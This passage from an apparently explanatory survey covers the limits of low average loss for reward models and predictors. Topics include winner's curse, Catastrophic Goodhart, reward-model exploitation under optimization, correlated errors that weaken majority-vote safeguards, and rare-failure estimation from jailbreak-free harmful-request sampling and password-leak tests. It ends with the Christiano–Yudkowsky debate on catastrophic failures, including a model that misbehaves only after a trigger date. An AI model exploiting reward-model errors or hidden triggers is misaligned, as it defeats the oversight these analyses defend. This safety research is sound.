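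With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, total costs can differ by at most 100 and $H$ is 9,900. An excess of one millionth of a nat and ratios of 1 limit the extra cost to 14. If the computed policy reaches some situation 100 times as often as the training data did, the limit rises to 707, more than the largest possible difference. Multiplying the KL by the ratio before taking the square root, as in the earlier bounds, lowers the limit to 77. In general, though, the growth with the square root is unavoidable. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves for reward learning that, for any learning method, there is a true reward for which the regret is of the order of $\sqrt{c\,\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error.

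The ratio for $\pi'$ reflects a limit of the data, since no method can reliably match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any examples. The planner's ratio $c_{\hat\pi}$ is a more serious problem because the planner tends to make it large. Where data are scarce, the model may predict much better outcomes than the real system would produce, and the planner then chooses policies that visit those regions. Ross and Bagnell address this by repeatedly collecting data with the current policy, retraining the model, and planning again. The resulting guarantee no longer contains $c_{\hat\pi}$, but the method requires running bad policies on the real system, which may be unacceptable if one failure is catastrophic.

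Another option is to stop using the average as the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a substitute goal that matches the intended one in nearly all training situations. Such an agent can come close to the best average score, then fail when situations where the two goals differ become common. Training that minimizes the largest expected regret over all situations prevents this, if the training succeeds.

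### Search favours overrated plans

Suppose a model greatly overrates one plan in 10,000. A system that picks a plan at random has a 0.01% chance of picking an overrated one. A system that examines 10,000 randomly drawn plans has a $1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 63%, chance of finding at least one, and it chooses that plan over all the sound ones if the error is large enough. Examining 1,000 plans gives a 9.5% chance, and examining 100,000 makes it almost certain. Search is therefore a form of distribution shift that the system itself causes. Choosing the best of $N$ draws makes any kind of plan at most $N$ times as likely to be picked as it would be in a single random draw, so the importance ratio is at most $N$.

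Small random errors also make search favour overrated plans. If all the plans are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its average overestimate as $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables (1.5 for ten plans and 3.9 for 10,000). Statisticians call this the winner's curse or optimizer's curse. If the plans differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the real fraction of the lead as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality.

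Suppose a model scores 10,000 plans, and the plans' true quality and the model's ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score then has a true quality of 2.7 on average, so the search is well worth doing even though the model overestimates that plan. Now suppose each plan also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving 20 extra points by mistake. The model's mean squared error rises only from 1.00 to 1.04, but the average true quality of the chosen plan falls to about 1.1.

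*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. It models the score as true utility plus an independent error and considers only plans whose score exceeds a threshold. If very large errors are rare enough (a light tail) and utility has no upper bound, the average utility of these plans grows without limit as the threshold rises. An error has a heavy tail if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential. If the error has a heavy tail and utility has a sufficiently lighter one, the average utility of the selected plans falls back to that of a random plan as the threshold rises, because almost all of the highest-scoring plans owe their scores to error.

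More data or a separate test set does not always help. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a treatment whose benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99.9% of the maximum, then drops to zero. A straight line fitted to unlimited, randomly assigned data has a mean squared error below 0.04% of the squared peak benefit. For a model that forecasts a normal distribution of fixed width, log loss is squared error up to constants. The line's predicted benefit is highest at the maximum dose, where it is 99.95% of the peak, but a patient given that dose gets no benefit. Splitting the data and fitting a second model to check the first gives the same line and the same wrong prediction. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that is flexible enough to represent the true relationship but has the usual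 penalty against overfitting, which biases its estimates where data are sparse.

They also surveyed ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that reported gains from optimizing decisions with a fitted model. All but two used a model of the same kind to estimate the gain, and 25 defended the estimate by citing the model's predictive accuracy.

### What low error guarantees about an optimized policy

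*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) contains the most direct theorems on this question. Lukas, a co-author, summarizes them in a LessWrong post. Developers train a reward model, which predicts how good an action is in a given state, on examples from a distribution $D$, then compute the policy that is best according to the learned reward. The error is the average absolute difference between learned and true reward under $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst possible one. The paper calls $D$ safe if every reward model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$.

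If $D$ gives some probability to every state and action, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. The reason is that the learned reward then has to be nearly right everywhere. The paper proves that this condition is sufficient:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of total return}}{\text{range of reward}} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

No condition of this form could be looser by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The condition is hard to meet because it depends on the minimum, which is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. Suppose there are a million combinations, all equally common, and the regret limit is 0.1. Even in the most favourable case, the average error must be below 0.000007% of the reward range. For a chatbot, which has vastly more than a million possible answers, it would have to be even lower.

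For a fixed $\varepsilon$, high regret remains possible whenever some bad policy uses only states and actions whose total probability under $D$ is below $\varepsilon$. The proof constructs a reward model that gives the highest reward to everything this policy does and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error is below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under it. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Training data are unlikely to contain harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, so a reward model could rate such answers highly with almost no increase in average error.

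Collecting better data does not always solve the problem. Suppose there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies and no two of them share a state-action pair. If we add up the total probability $D$ gives to each policy's pairs, the sum is at most 1, so at least one bad policy has too little coverage. The paper concludes that no distribution is safe in this case. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer would be enough. The paper also gives an exact test for safety, a set of linear inequalities on $D$, but computing them requires the true reward, which is what the developers were trying to learn.

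These results use average absolute error, but they also apply to models trained with cross-entropy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Minimizing its cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Lukas notes that an upper bound on absolute error gives an upper bound on this KL divergence and several other losses, so a reward model that causes a failure in the absolute-error setting also has a low KL divergence.

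### What regularization changes

Developers rarely train a policy to maximize the learned reward alone. In RLHF they subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, usually the language model before RLHF. This divergence measures how far the policy has moved and is separate from the excess loss, which measures the predictor's error. *Perils* proves that if every state and action has some probability in the training data and the reference policy leaves room for improvement, a small enough reward error guarantees a regularized policy with lower regret than the reference. For a fixed error, however, if the worst possible policy is rare enough in the data, some reward model with a low error still leads to high regret despite the penalty.

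A short calculation shows why. The best policy under the penalty is what *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilt of the reference:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer with probability one in a billion and all other answers have equal reward. For the harmful answer to reach a probability of one half, the reward model must overrate it by $\lambda \ln 10^9$, or about $21\lambda$. Because the answer is rare, this adds only about $2 \times 10^{-8}\lambda$ to the average error. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the reward model would have to overrate it by only a third more, and the average error would rise by even less. For RLHF, the paper finds that the guarantee fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is unlikely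 enough to give. Lukas expects this to hold for real language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

The same formula shows that the penalty works when the learned reward has a small enough range. If the reward can vary by at most $5\lambda$, no answer becomes more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as before. The one-in-a-billion answer then stays below one in six million, and the importance-ratio bound applies with $c = 148$. Limiting the range of the reward model's output therefore gives a guarantee that a low average error cannot, but good answers that the reference policy rarely gives also stay rare.

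Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely without such a limit. If the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference. These policies very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous reward. If that reward comes from error, their average true utility is no better than the reference policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, reducing the penalty does raise true utility.

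### Errors that several models share

Developers sometimes hope to catch one model's mistakes by taking a majority vote among several. Suppose nine models each fail on one case in 10,000. If their failures are independent, a majority fails together about once in $10^{18}$ cases, but if they all fail on the same cases, the majority fails once in 10,000, as often as a single model. Each model's average loss is the same either way, so it can't be used to determine whether the failures overlap.

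*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among $N$ models, each correct with probability $p$ and with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

This falls towards zero as $N$ grows if the errors are independent, but levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$ if they are correlated. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' errors have a common cause, majority voting has an error floor that remains however many models are added.

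Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Improving models' average accuracy may therefore make voting among them a less useful safeguard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relation between two sentences and found that their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent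 judges of the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two groups of models can have the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure. Any system that selects one of the models' answers must fail when all of them are wrong. In a test of 67 models on competition mathematics, all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Voting can also fail when at least one model is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

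Voting helps when the errors differ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems to this effect. The votes came from repeated attempts by a single model, whose mistakes varied between attempts. Choosing varied models also helps, though by less. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. On one benchmark, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the rate fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions, a much smaller reduction than independent errors would give.

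### Worst cases and trained networks

The *Perils* theorems concern the worst case. They count a distribution as unsafe if even one bad reward model has a low error on it, however unlikely any training method is to produce that model. *Perils* acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how far these failures explain the ones that developers see.

Some evidence suggests that networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs aren't arbitrary. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often approach a constant, close to the best guess without seeing the input. A reward model that behaves this way would give the emoji answer a middling score, and a search would usually pass over it. The same tendency may be dangerous in a predictor of harm. If the average action has a risk of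 0.001, an unfamiliar and very dangerous action could get a forecast near 0.001, and a system that blocks actions above 0.01 would let it through.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model had a roughly normal distribution, and most of their other samples also looked light-tailed. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is good evidence against the most extreme failure in those two models. It is weaker evidence about larger models, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to show much about answers with a probability of one in a billion. Their reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues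 think that real errors probably are not.

Less extreme failures can occur without an unlucky reward model. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. They applied a published matching algorithm and evaluated it with its published method, which relies on a fitted model, and found an apparent gain of about 60%. Earlier papers had used such methods to report gains of 22% to 75% for real refugees. The optimizer exploited ordinary errors in the model, which nobody had planted. In the simulation this only inflated the estimated gain, because all assignments were equally good, but where some choices are harmful, the same overestimation could lead the optimizer to choose them. The simulation does not show that the real algorithm fails, and its designers have since established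 its gains using estimates that don't depend on a model.

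## Theory: whether held-out data can reveal rare failures

All the failures described so far could happen even if developers knew a model's average loss exactly. In practice, developers estimate it from a finite test set, and the estimate can be badly wrong because log loss has no upper limit. Whether the true average is small, large or infinite may depend on a case too rare to appear in the test set.

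### A perfect score with an infinite loss

Suppose a machine fails on one run in 100,000. If a developer records 1,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that none of them is a failure, in which case a model that predicts the observed frequency gives failure a probability of zero. If the developer holds out another 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that these contain no failure either, in which case the model's held-out cross-entropy is a perfect 0 nats. But its true cross-entropy and KL divergence are both infinite.

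For most decisions this makes no difference. The model leads to a mistake only if the precaution costs less than 1/100,000 of the harm, and even then the regret is below 1/100,000 of the harm. The divergence is infinite because it gives so much weight to thresholds near zero. But the model matters when the harm is enormous. If the harm is a million times as costly as the precaution, skipping the precaution saves its cost of 1 unit per run but loses 10 units on average.

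A common fix is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data. The forecast becomes 1/1,002, and the excess loss drops from infinity to 0.0009 nats. But the forecast is now about a hundred times too high, so anyone with a threshold between 0.00001 and 0.001 takes a needless precaution. The largest regret across thresholds is about a hundred times larger than for the model with infinite loss.

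Neural language models avoid exact zeros, but the problem returns for whole texts, because training sets no minimum for the probability of texts that are missing from the data. If texts can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and a model's probabilities must become arbitrarily small because they add up to 1. We can therefore pick texts $x_1, x_2, \dots$ to which the model gives probabilities of at most $e^{-2^k}$. Now suppose that the world produces $x_k$ with probability $\eta/2^k$ and otherwise behaves exactly as before. These texts add at least

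$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\eta}{2^k}\cdot 2^k = \infty$$

to the cross-entropy, however small $\eta$ is. If $\eta$ is one in a billion, a test on a million texts has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them. Arbitrarily close to any true distribution, then, there is another on which the model's loss is infinite, and a finite test cannot rule it out.

Even a perfect model can have infinite cross-entropy. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a language with one letter, where very long strings are so common that the entropy is infinite. About 5% of strings have more than a million letters. The average loss on any sample is finite, but it grows without limit as the sample grows.

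### Putting a floor under the probabilities

These infinities matter little in practice if developers limit the length of texts and set a minimum probability for each token. For example, a developer could score a mixture of 99% of the model's distribution and 1% of a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens. This raises the loss on each token by at most 0.01 nats and caps it at 16.1 nats. The mixture is suitable only for scoring, because text sampled from it would contain the junk tokens described earlier.

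With a cap of $B$ nats, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent cases that is always enough to measure the average to within $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{B^2 \ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $B = 16.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 4.8 million. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so for documents of equal length the formula gives the number of documents rather than tokens. The formula is for the worst case, and real losses usually vary much less than the cap allows.

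When the loss has no known upper bound, developers sometimes use the largest loss they have seen instead. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with few labelled examples, does this in its experiment on cross-entropy. Its error rates stayed below the 5% target, but the paper presents them only as an empirical comparison, because the largest observed loss is not a guaranteed upper bound.

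Even an accurate average loss wouldn't reveal rare, large errors. The earlier model errs by 10 nats on one context in 10,000, which raises its average loss by 0.001 nats. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats, averaging over a million independent tokens gives the mean loss only to within about 0.006 nats. A hundred million tokens would give it to within 0.0006 nats, but the developer doesn't know the entropy of the data and so can't tell whether 0.001 nats of the loss came from errors.

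Inspecting the cases with the largest losses helps find rare failures only in some domains. A loss of 10 nats clearly indicates a mistake on a sum with one correct answer, but in ordinary prose it may just indicate a surprising word. More test data will turn up more cases of both kinds.

### Which comparisons a finite test can settle

Developers often need to know only which of two models is better. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask when held-out data can show this. Let $f$ measure how far a model is from the true distribution. They call $f$ strongly evaluable if some procedure, given enough real cases, will with high probability pick a model whose $f$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the other's. The required number of cases may depend on $\varepsilon$ and the confidence level, but not on the models or the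 true distribution. Weak evaluability requires only that the chosen model's $f$ be at most a constant $c$ times the other's, plus $\varepsilon$.

KL divergence fails even the weak requirement. The proof uses two models that assign the same probability to a common outcome. One model gives two rare outcomes probabilities of $\eta$ and $\eta e^{-M}$, and the other swaps these values. If either model is true, the other has a KL divergence from it of about $\eta M$, which is 2 nats when $\eta$ is one in a million and $M$ is two million. A test on 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing neither rare outcome, and then no procedure can do better than guessing which model is true.

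The example needs extremely small probabilities. With a cap of 16.1 nats per token, a model could reach $M = 2{,}000{,}000$ only on a text of at least 124,000 tokens. For a single token, the same $\eta$ would give a divergence of at most 0.000016 nats. Even without a cap, if utility is bounded, choosing the wrong model gives an average regret of at most $0.000002U$, because the total variation distance between the two models is one in a million. The theorem therefore shows that testing alone can't certify a low KL divergence, though it may still be able to certify low average regret.

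Aiyer and colleagues show that the coverage profile isn't weakly evaluable either, because of its sharp cut-off at $N$, even though it ignores how far a probability ratio exceeds $N$. Suppose an outcome occurs 99% of the time and a model gives it a probability of 9.9%. With $N = 10$, the ratio is exactly at the cut-off, so the model's coverage profile is 99%. If the outcome's true frequency were very slightly lower, the profile would be zero. A rival model with a profile of 1% would be much better in the first case and worse in the second, and no fixed number of tests could always distinguish the two cases.

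Evaluation becomes possible again if no ratio is close to $N$ and every possible outcome has some minimum probability. With $N = 10$, a margin of 1 around $N$, and a minimum probability of 0.001, the theorem requires about 4 million cases for 95% confidence. Most complete answers from a language model have probabilities far below 0.001, so this guarantee is of little use for them.

Error is much easier to estimate with a bounded test, which is a function that gives each output a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a program runs correctly. The error is the difference between the average score on real data and the average score on the model's output. About 18,000 real cases are enough to estimate the average on real data to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the scores have no upper limit, the difference is generally not even weakly evaluable.

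Developers can also take the largest difference over many tests. Over all possible yes/no tests, this is the total variation distance, which limits average regret. It is weakly evaluable with $c = 3$, but not with any smaller constant. A classical procedure for choosing between two models takes the outcomes that are more likely under the first model than under the second. It compares how often these outcomes occur in real data with the total probability each model gives them, and picks the model whose total is closer. The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

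A follow-up, *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026), proves that for any measure based on bounded tests, either finite data can estimate the measure to any precision or the best possible constant is 3. When the number $K$ of possible outcomes is finite, the measure can always be estimated, but the required sample can grow in proportion to $K/\varepsilon^2$. For 100,000 possible next tokens and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, that is around a billion cases for a single context, ignoring constant factors.

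A guarantee with a factor of three is useful only if at least one model is good. If the better model has a total variation distance of 0.1, the chosen one has at most 0.3 plus the tolerance. If the better model's distance is above one third, the guarantee rules nothing out, because no distance exceeds 1. On long texts, even a small error per token can raise the distance above one third.

### When perplexity picks the closer model

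Perplexity doesn't reliably rank models by total variation, even to within a constant factor. Suppose one model is accurate except that it gives a probability of $e^{-1000}$ to something that happens once in a thousand cases. Its total variation from the true distribution is 0.001, but its excess loss is about 1 nat. A second model puts 30% of its probability on impossible outcomes and is otherwise correct. Its total variation is 0.3, but its excess loss is only 0.36 nats, so it has the lower perplexity. Aiyer and colleagues also define a KL divergence that leaves out the worst few cases, and prove that perplexity can't rank models by that either.

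Perplexity does work if one of the two models is close to the truth on every outcome. All its probabilities must be within a fraction $\Delta$ of the true ones, with $\Delta$ of the order of $\varepsilon^2$. The test can then be fairly small because a bad model is unlikely to beat the truth by luck. If a model's total variation distance is $t$, the chance that it gives $m$ independent cases at least as high a likelihood as the true distribution does is at most

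$$e^{-mt^2/2}$$

For $t = 0.1$ and $m = 1{,}000$, that is 0.7%. If one candidate is almost the truth, beating it is almost as hard.

The condition is very hard to meet for long texts. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 requires probabilities accurate to about 1%. The total log probability of a 500-token text must therefore be accurate to within about 0.01 nats. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' central estimate for the best open model they tested implies an average excess of about 32 nats over a text that long. The theorem may apply to a forecaster of a few simple outcomes, but it doesn't justify ranking language models by their loss on whole documents.

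### Testing for failures directly

A developer who can recognize a failure can count failures instead of averaging log losses. Each case then scores 0 or 1, so a single unseen case can't have an unlimited effect on the average. But passing every test doesn't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-r)^n$, which is about 5% when $r$ is $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a rate of 3 in 10,000 remains plausible, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests without a failure, all drawn from the same distribution as the queries in use.

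Counts of outright failures also miss variation in the model's own output. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-tuned open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to obtain banking details, without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the likeliest token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful:

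| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which models looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. The judge's errors matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the model never gave any.

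### Forecasting the worst case from the highest scores

Extreme-value forecasts use near misses as well as failures. Erik Jones and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025. The developer measures the probability $p$ of an unwanted behaviour on each test prompt and converts it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 become −1.5, 0.4 and 4.6. The developer then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in $n$ should exceed.

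Suppose the line predicts that one prompt in 1,000 will score above −2, and that this share falls by a factor of $e$ with each further point. At a score of −2, the model shows the behaviour 0.06% of the time. The line then predicts that one prompt in 100,000 will score above 2.6, where the model shows the behaviour 93% of the time. So a model that seems nearly harmless on a thousand prompts could be expected to misbehave almost every time on the worst of 100,000. That worst prompt has a 63% chance of scoring above the forecast 2.6, so the forecast isn't an upper limit.

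Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that the method usually overestimates the worst score, which is the safer error. With ten top scores and a deployment up to 10,000 times the size of the test, it overestimates on average if the tail has the assumed shape. The overestimate is larger for lighter tails and smaller for heavier ones. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied greatly with the kind of score and the size of the test.

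The dangerous error occurs when the test contains no example of a rare type of failure. In one experiment, an agent moves through small grids, about 0.15% of which are full of traps. A test on 100 grids has an 86% chance of including none of these, while a deployment on 2,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. When the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary grids, so extending the line fitted to those scores gives no information about the traps.

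Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst cases become easier to predict. The fine-tuning reduces a forecastability loss, which is a weighted sum of squared differences between the forecast scores and the actual highest scores in a larger sample. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly redraw which cases belong to the small test and which to the larger sample.

A model's failures can become easier to predict because they have become more likely. In an illustrative run, a language model had to keep a password secret. Before fine-tuning, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a leak probability of 35%, while the actual value was 93%. After fine-tuning, both were about 98%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any update that would reduce the forecast error by raising a case's risk.

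With this safeguard, they fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters on some passwords and tested it on others. The squared forecast error for the worst prompt, measured in log probability, fell by a factor of about 60. Ordinary fine-tuning to reduce leaks lowered it by a factor of less than 20. Both methods cut the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but the forecastability loss changed the model's behaviour on normal conversations over a hundred times less. In the grids, the worst regret fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The forecasts improved about equally under the two methods, by factors of 14 and 15, but a simple correction of the fitted line raised these to 52 and 26.

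These are good results on small, artificial tasks. The passwords were new to the model, but the fine-tuning data included the same type of attack prompt that caused the rare failures. The method can't prepare a model for a type of failure that is also missing from the fine-tuning data.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another approach makes failures common, counts them, and corrects for having made them common. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and draw answers $x_i$ from the altered model $q$. They count each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model $p$ was to give it:

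$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered model gives each of those harmful answers a thousand times more often. In 500 samples, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers. Each is weighted by 1/1000, so the estimate is about $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones.

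Angell and colleagues found that this technique, importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works badly if the altered model rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives, so they mix the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer. Harmless-looking rewrites of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording doesn't establish a low risk for another. But Angell and colleagues could still predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries by applying extreme-value theory to estimates for many queries.

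Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center studied a version of the problem in which the rare event depends on the input. The model always outputs its most likely token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it output a particular token. Parulekar and Liu test methods for this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), using small transformers with one, two or four layers and probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

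Importance sampling over inputs often estimates these probabilities as zero because it never finds an input that triggers the token. Wu and Hilton's alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of the model's recorded internal activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, so 30,000 activations give 900 million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they generally aren't, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

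Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into a series of more common ones. They start with a population of activations, keep those that come closest to producing the target token, make varied copies of them, and repeat. If they keep half in each round, the token's estimated probability after 30 rounds is $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion. The copies follow a distribution fitted to the model's real activations, so a poor fit biases the estimate.

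Comparing these estimators brings back the problem of infinite losses. The measure that Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero, and they avoid this with a correction that requires the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu keep the loss finite by changing the weights on different probability levels. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, their loss is

$$\int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^\alpha}\,dt$$

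The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight finite at zero, and a larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates. When the two penalties are roughly equal, their method beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they would be for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, quadratic logit decomposition can perform better because its estimates tend to be too high.

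## Safety arguments that rest on an accurate predictor

No feasible test can rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion queries, so several researchers have tried to argue for safety from how a predictor learns. All of these arguments require some condition beyond a low average loss.

### Good averages and a separate guarantee

In 2018, Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated whether ordinary training could produce a trustworthy AI system. Christiano proposed building capable systems in stages, with many copies of the current model working together to judge the next one. He hoped to guarantee both that the system performs well on average and that it never fails catastrophically.

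Yudkowsky expected training to produce a function that mostly matches the labelled data but has "weird squiggles", which are inputs that look typical but lead to the wrong output. He thought a powerful system would often run into them because its own search for good outputs produces unusual inputs.

Christiano replied that developers would keep training on exactly the inputs the system generates. In his view, the evidence so far suggests that neural networks trained this way behave as if they had an online regret bound, which limits the total shortfall over time even if the inputs keep changing. Suppose the total shortfall over $T$ decisions is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the stakes of one decision. Over a million decisions, the limit is 1,000 times those stakes. That averages 0.1% of the stakes per decision, but it also allows 1,000 decisions that each lose the full stakes.

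Christiano agreed that this is not enough if a single failure could be irreversible, for instance if the model dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it, so he wanted the second guarantee. He defined a catastrophic failure as one from which nobody could recover even if it happened in the lab. A model can avoid such failures without matching the intended behaviour exactly, because it can keep a wide margin from anything irreversible. He hoped that keeping this margin would not be much harder than doing the task, and that training could distinguish between models that keep it and models that would fail somewhere.

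Christiano proposed training for the worst case by turning it into an average case. About half of the judge's tasks would be to search for an input on which the current model misbehaves, so a judge that does well on average must be good at this search. Another participant objected that the judge might succeed on nearly every model and fail on the one that mattered. Christiano answered that the judge faces the current model repeatedly, so failing on it would lower the average. Once a model seemed sound, developers could also freeze it and search for much longer. This works only if the search is feasible, which is doubtful for a model that misbehaves only once a particular date arrives, as in Hilton's example. Christiano thought that if nobody could train a model to pass such a check, there would be no good alternative.

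A participant also objected that utility is often not linear in the policy. The two guarantees together amount to maximizing

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o,\,a\sim\pi}\left[f(o,a)\right] - \max_o c(o,\pi(o))$$

where $f$ scores an action $a$ after an observation $o$, and $c$ measures how catastrophic the policy's behaviour is. The first term simply adds up scores for separate decisions. In programming, though, one wrong character can crash the program, so the value of getting one character right depends on all the others.

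The participant also gave the example of several copies of an AI that have to meet. Suppose two copies each go to place A with probability $p$ and otherwise to place B. They meet with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 1 if $p$ is 0 or 1 but one half if $p$ is 0.5. A judge who scores each copy's choice separately has no reason to prefer any value of $p$.

In response, Christiano proposed scoring each decision by its marginal effect, given what the rest of the system does. If $p$ is 0.6, going to A is slightly better, and training should push $p$ to 1. At exactly 0.5, the marginal effect is zero and training can get stuck. Christiano acknowledged such traps and left them to the overseer, who could score a mistake by how much it would matter in the finished system. He added that every decision-maker faces similar problems, so they count against his plan only if an unaligned competitor would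 handle them better.

He also said that the guarantee against catastrophe was meant to stop the importance of single decisions from growing out of control, not to fix the linear approximation. Bounded utility plays the same role in the Pinsker bound, and this seems the right way to combine an average with a worst case. But neither side had a proof that training can deliver the guarantee against catastrophe. Christiano thought there was a better than one in three chance that alignment methods will scale up without much extra work, and he estimated that Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that they won't.

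### Imitating people

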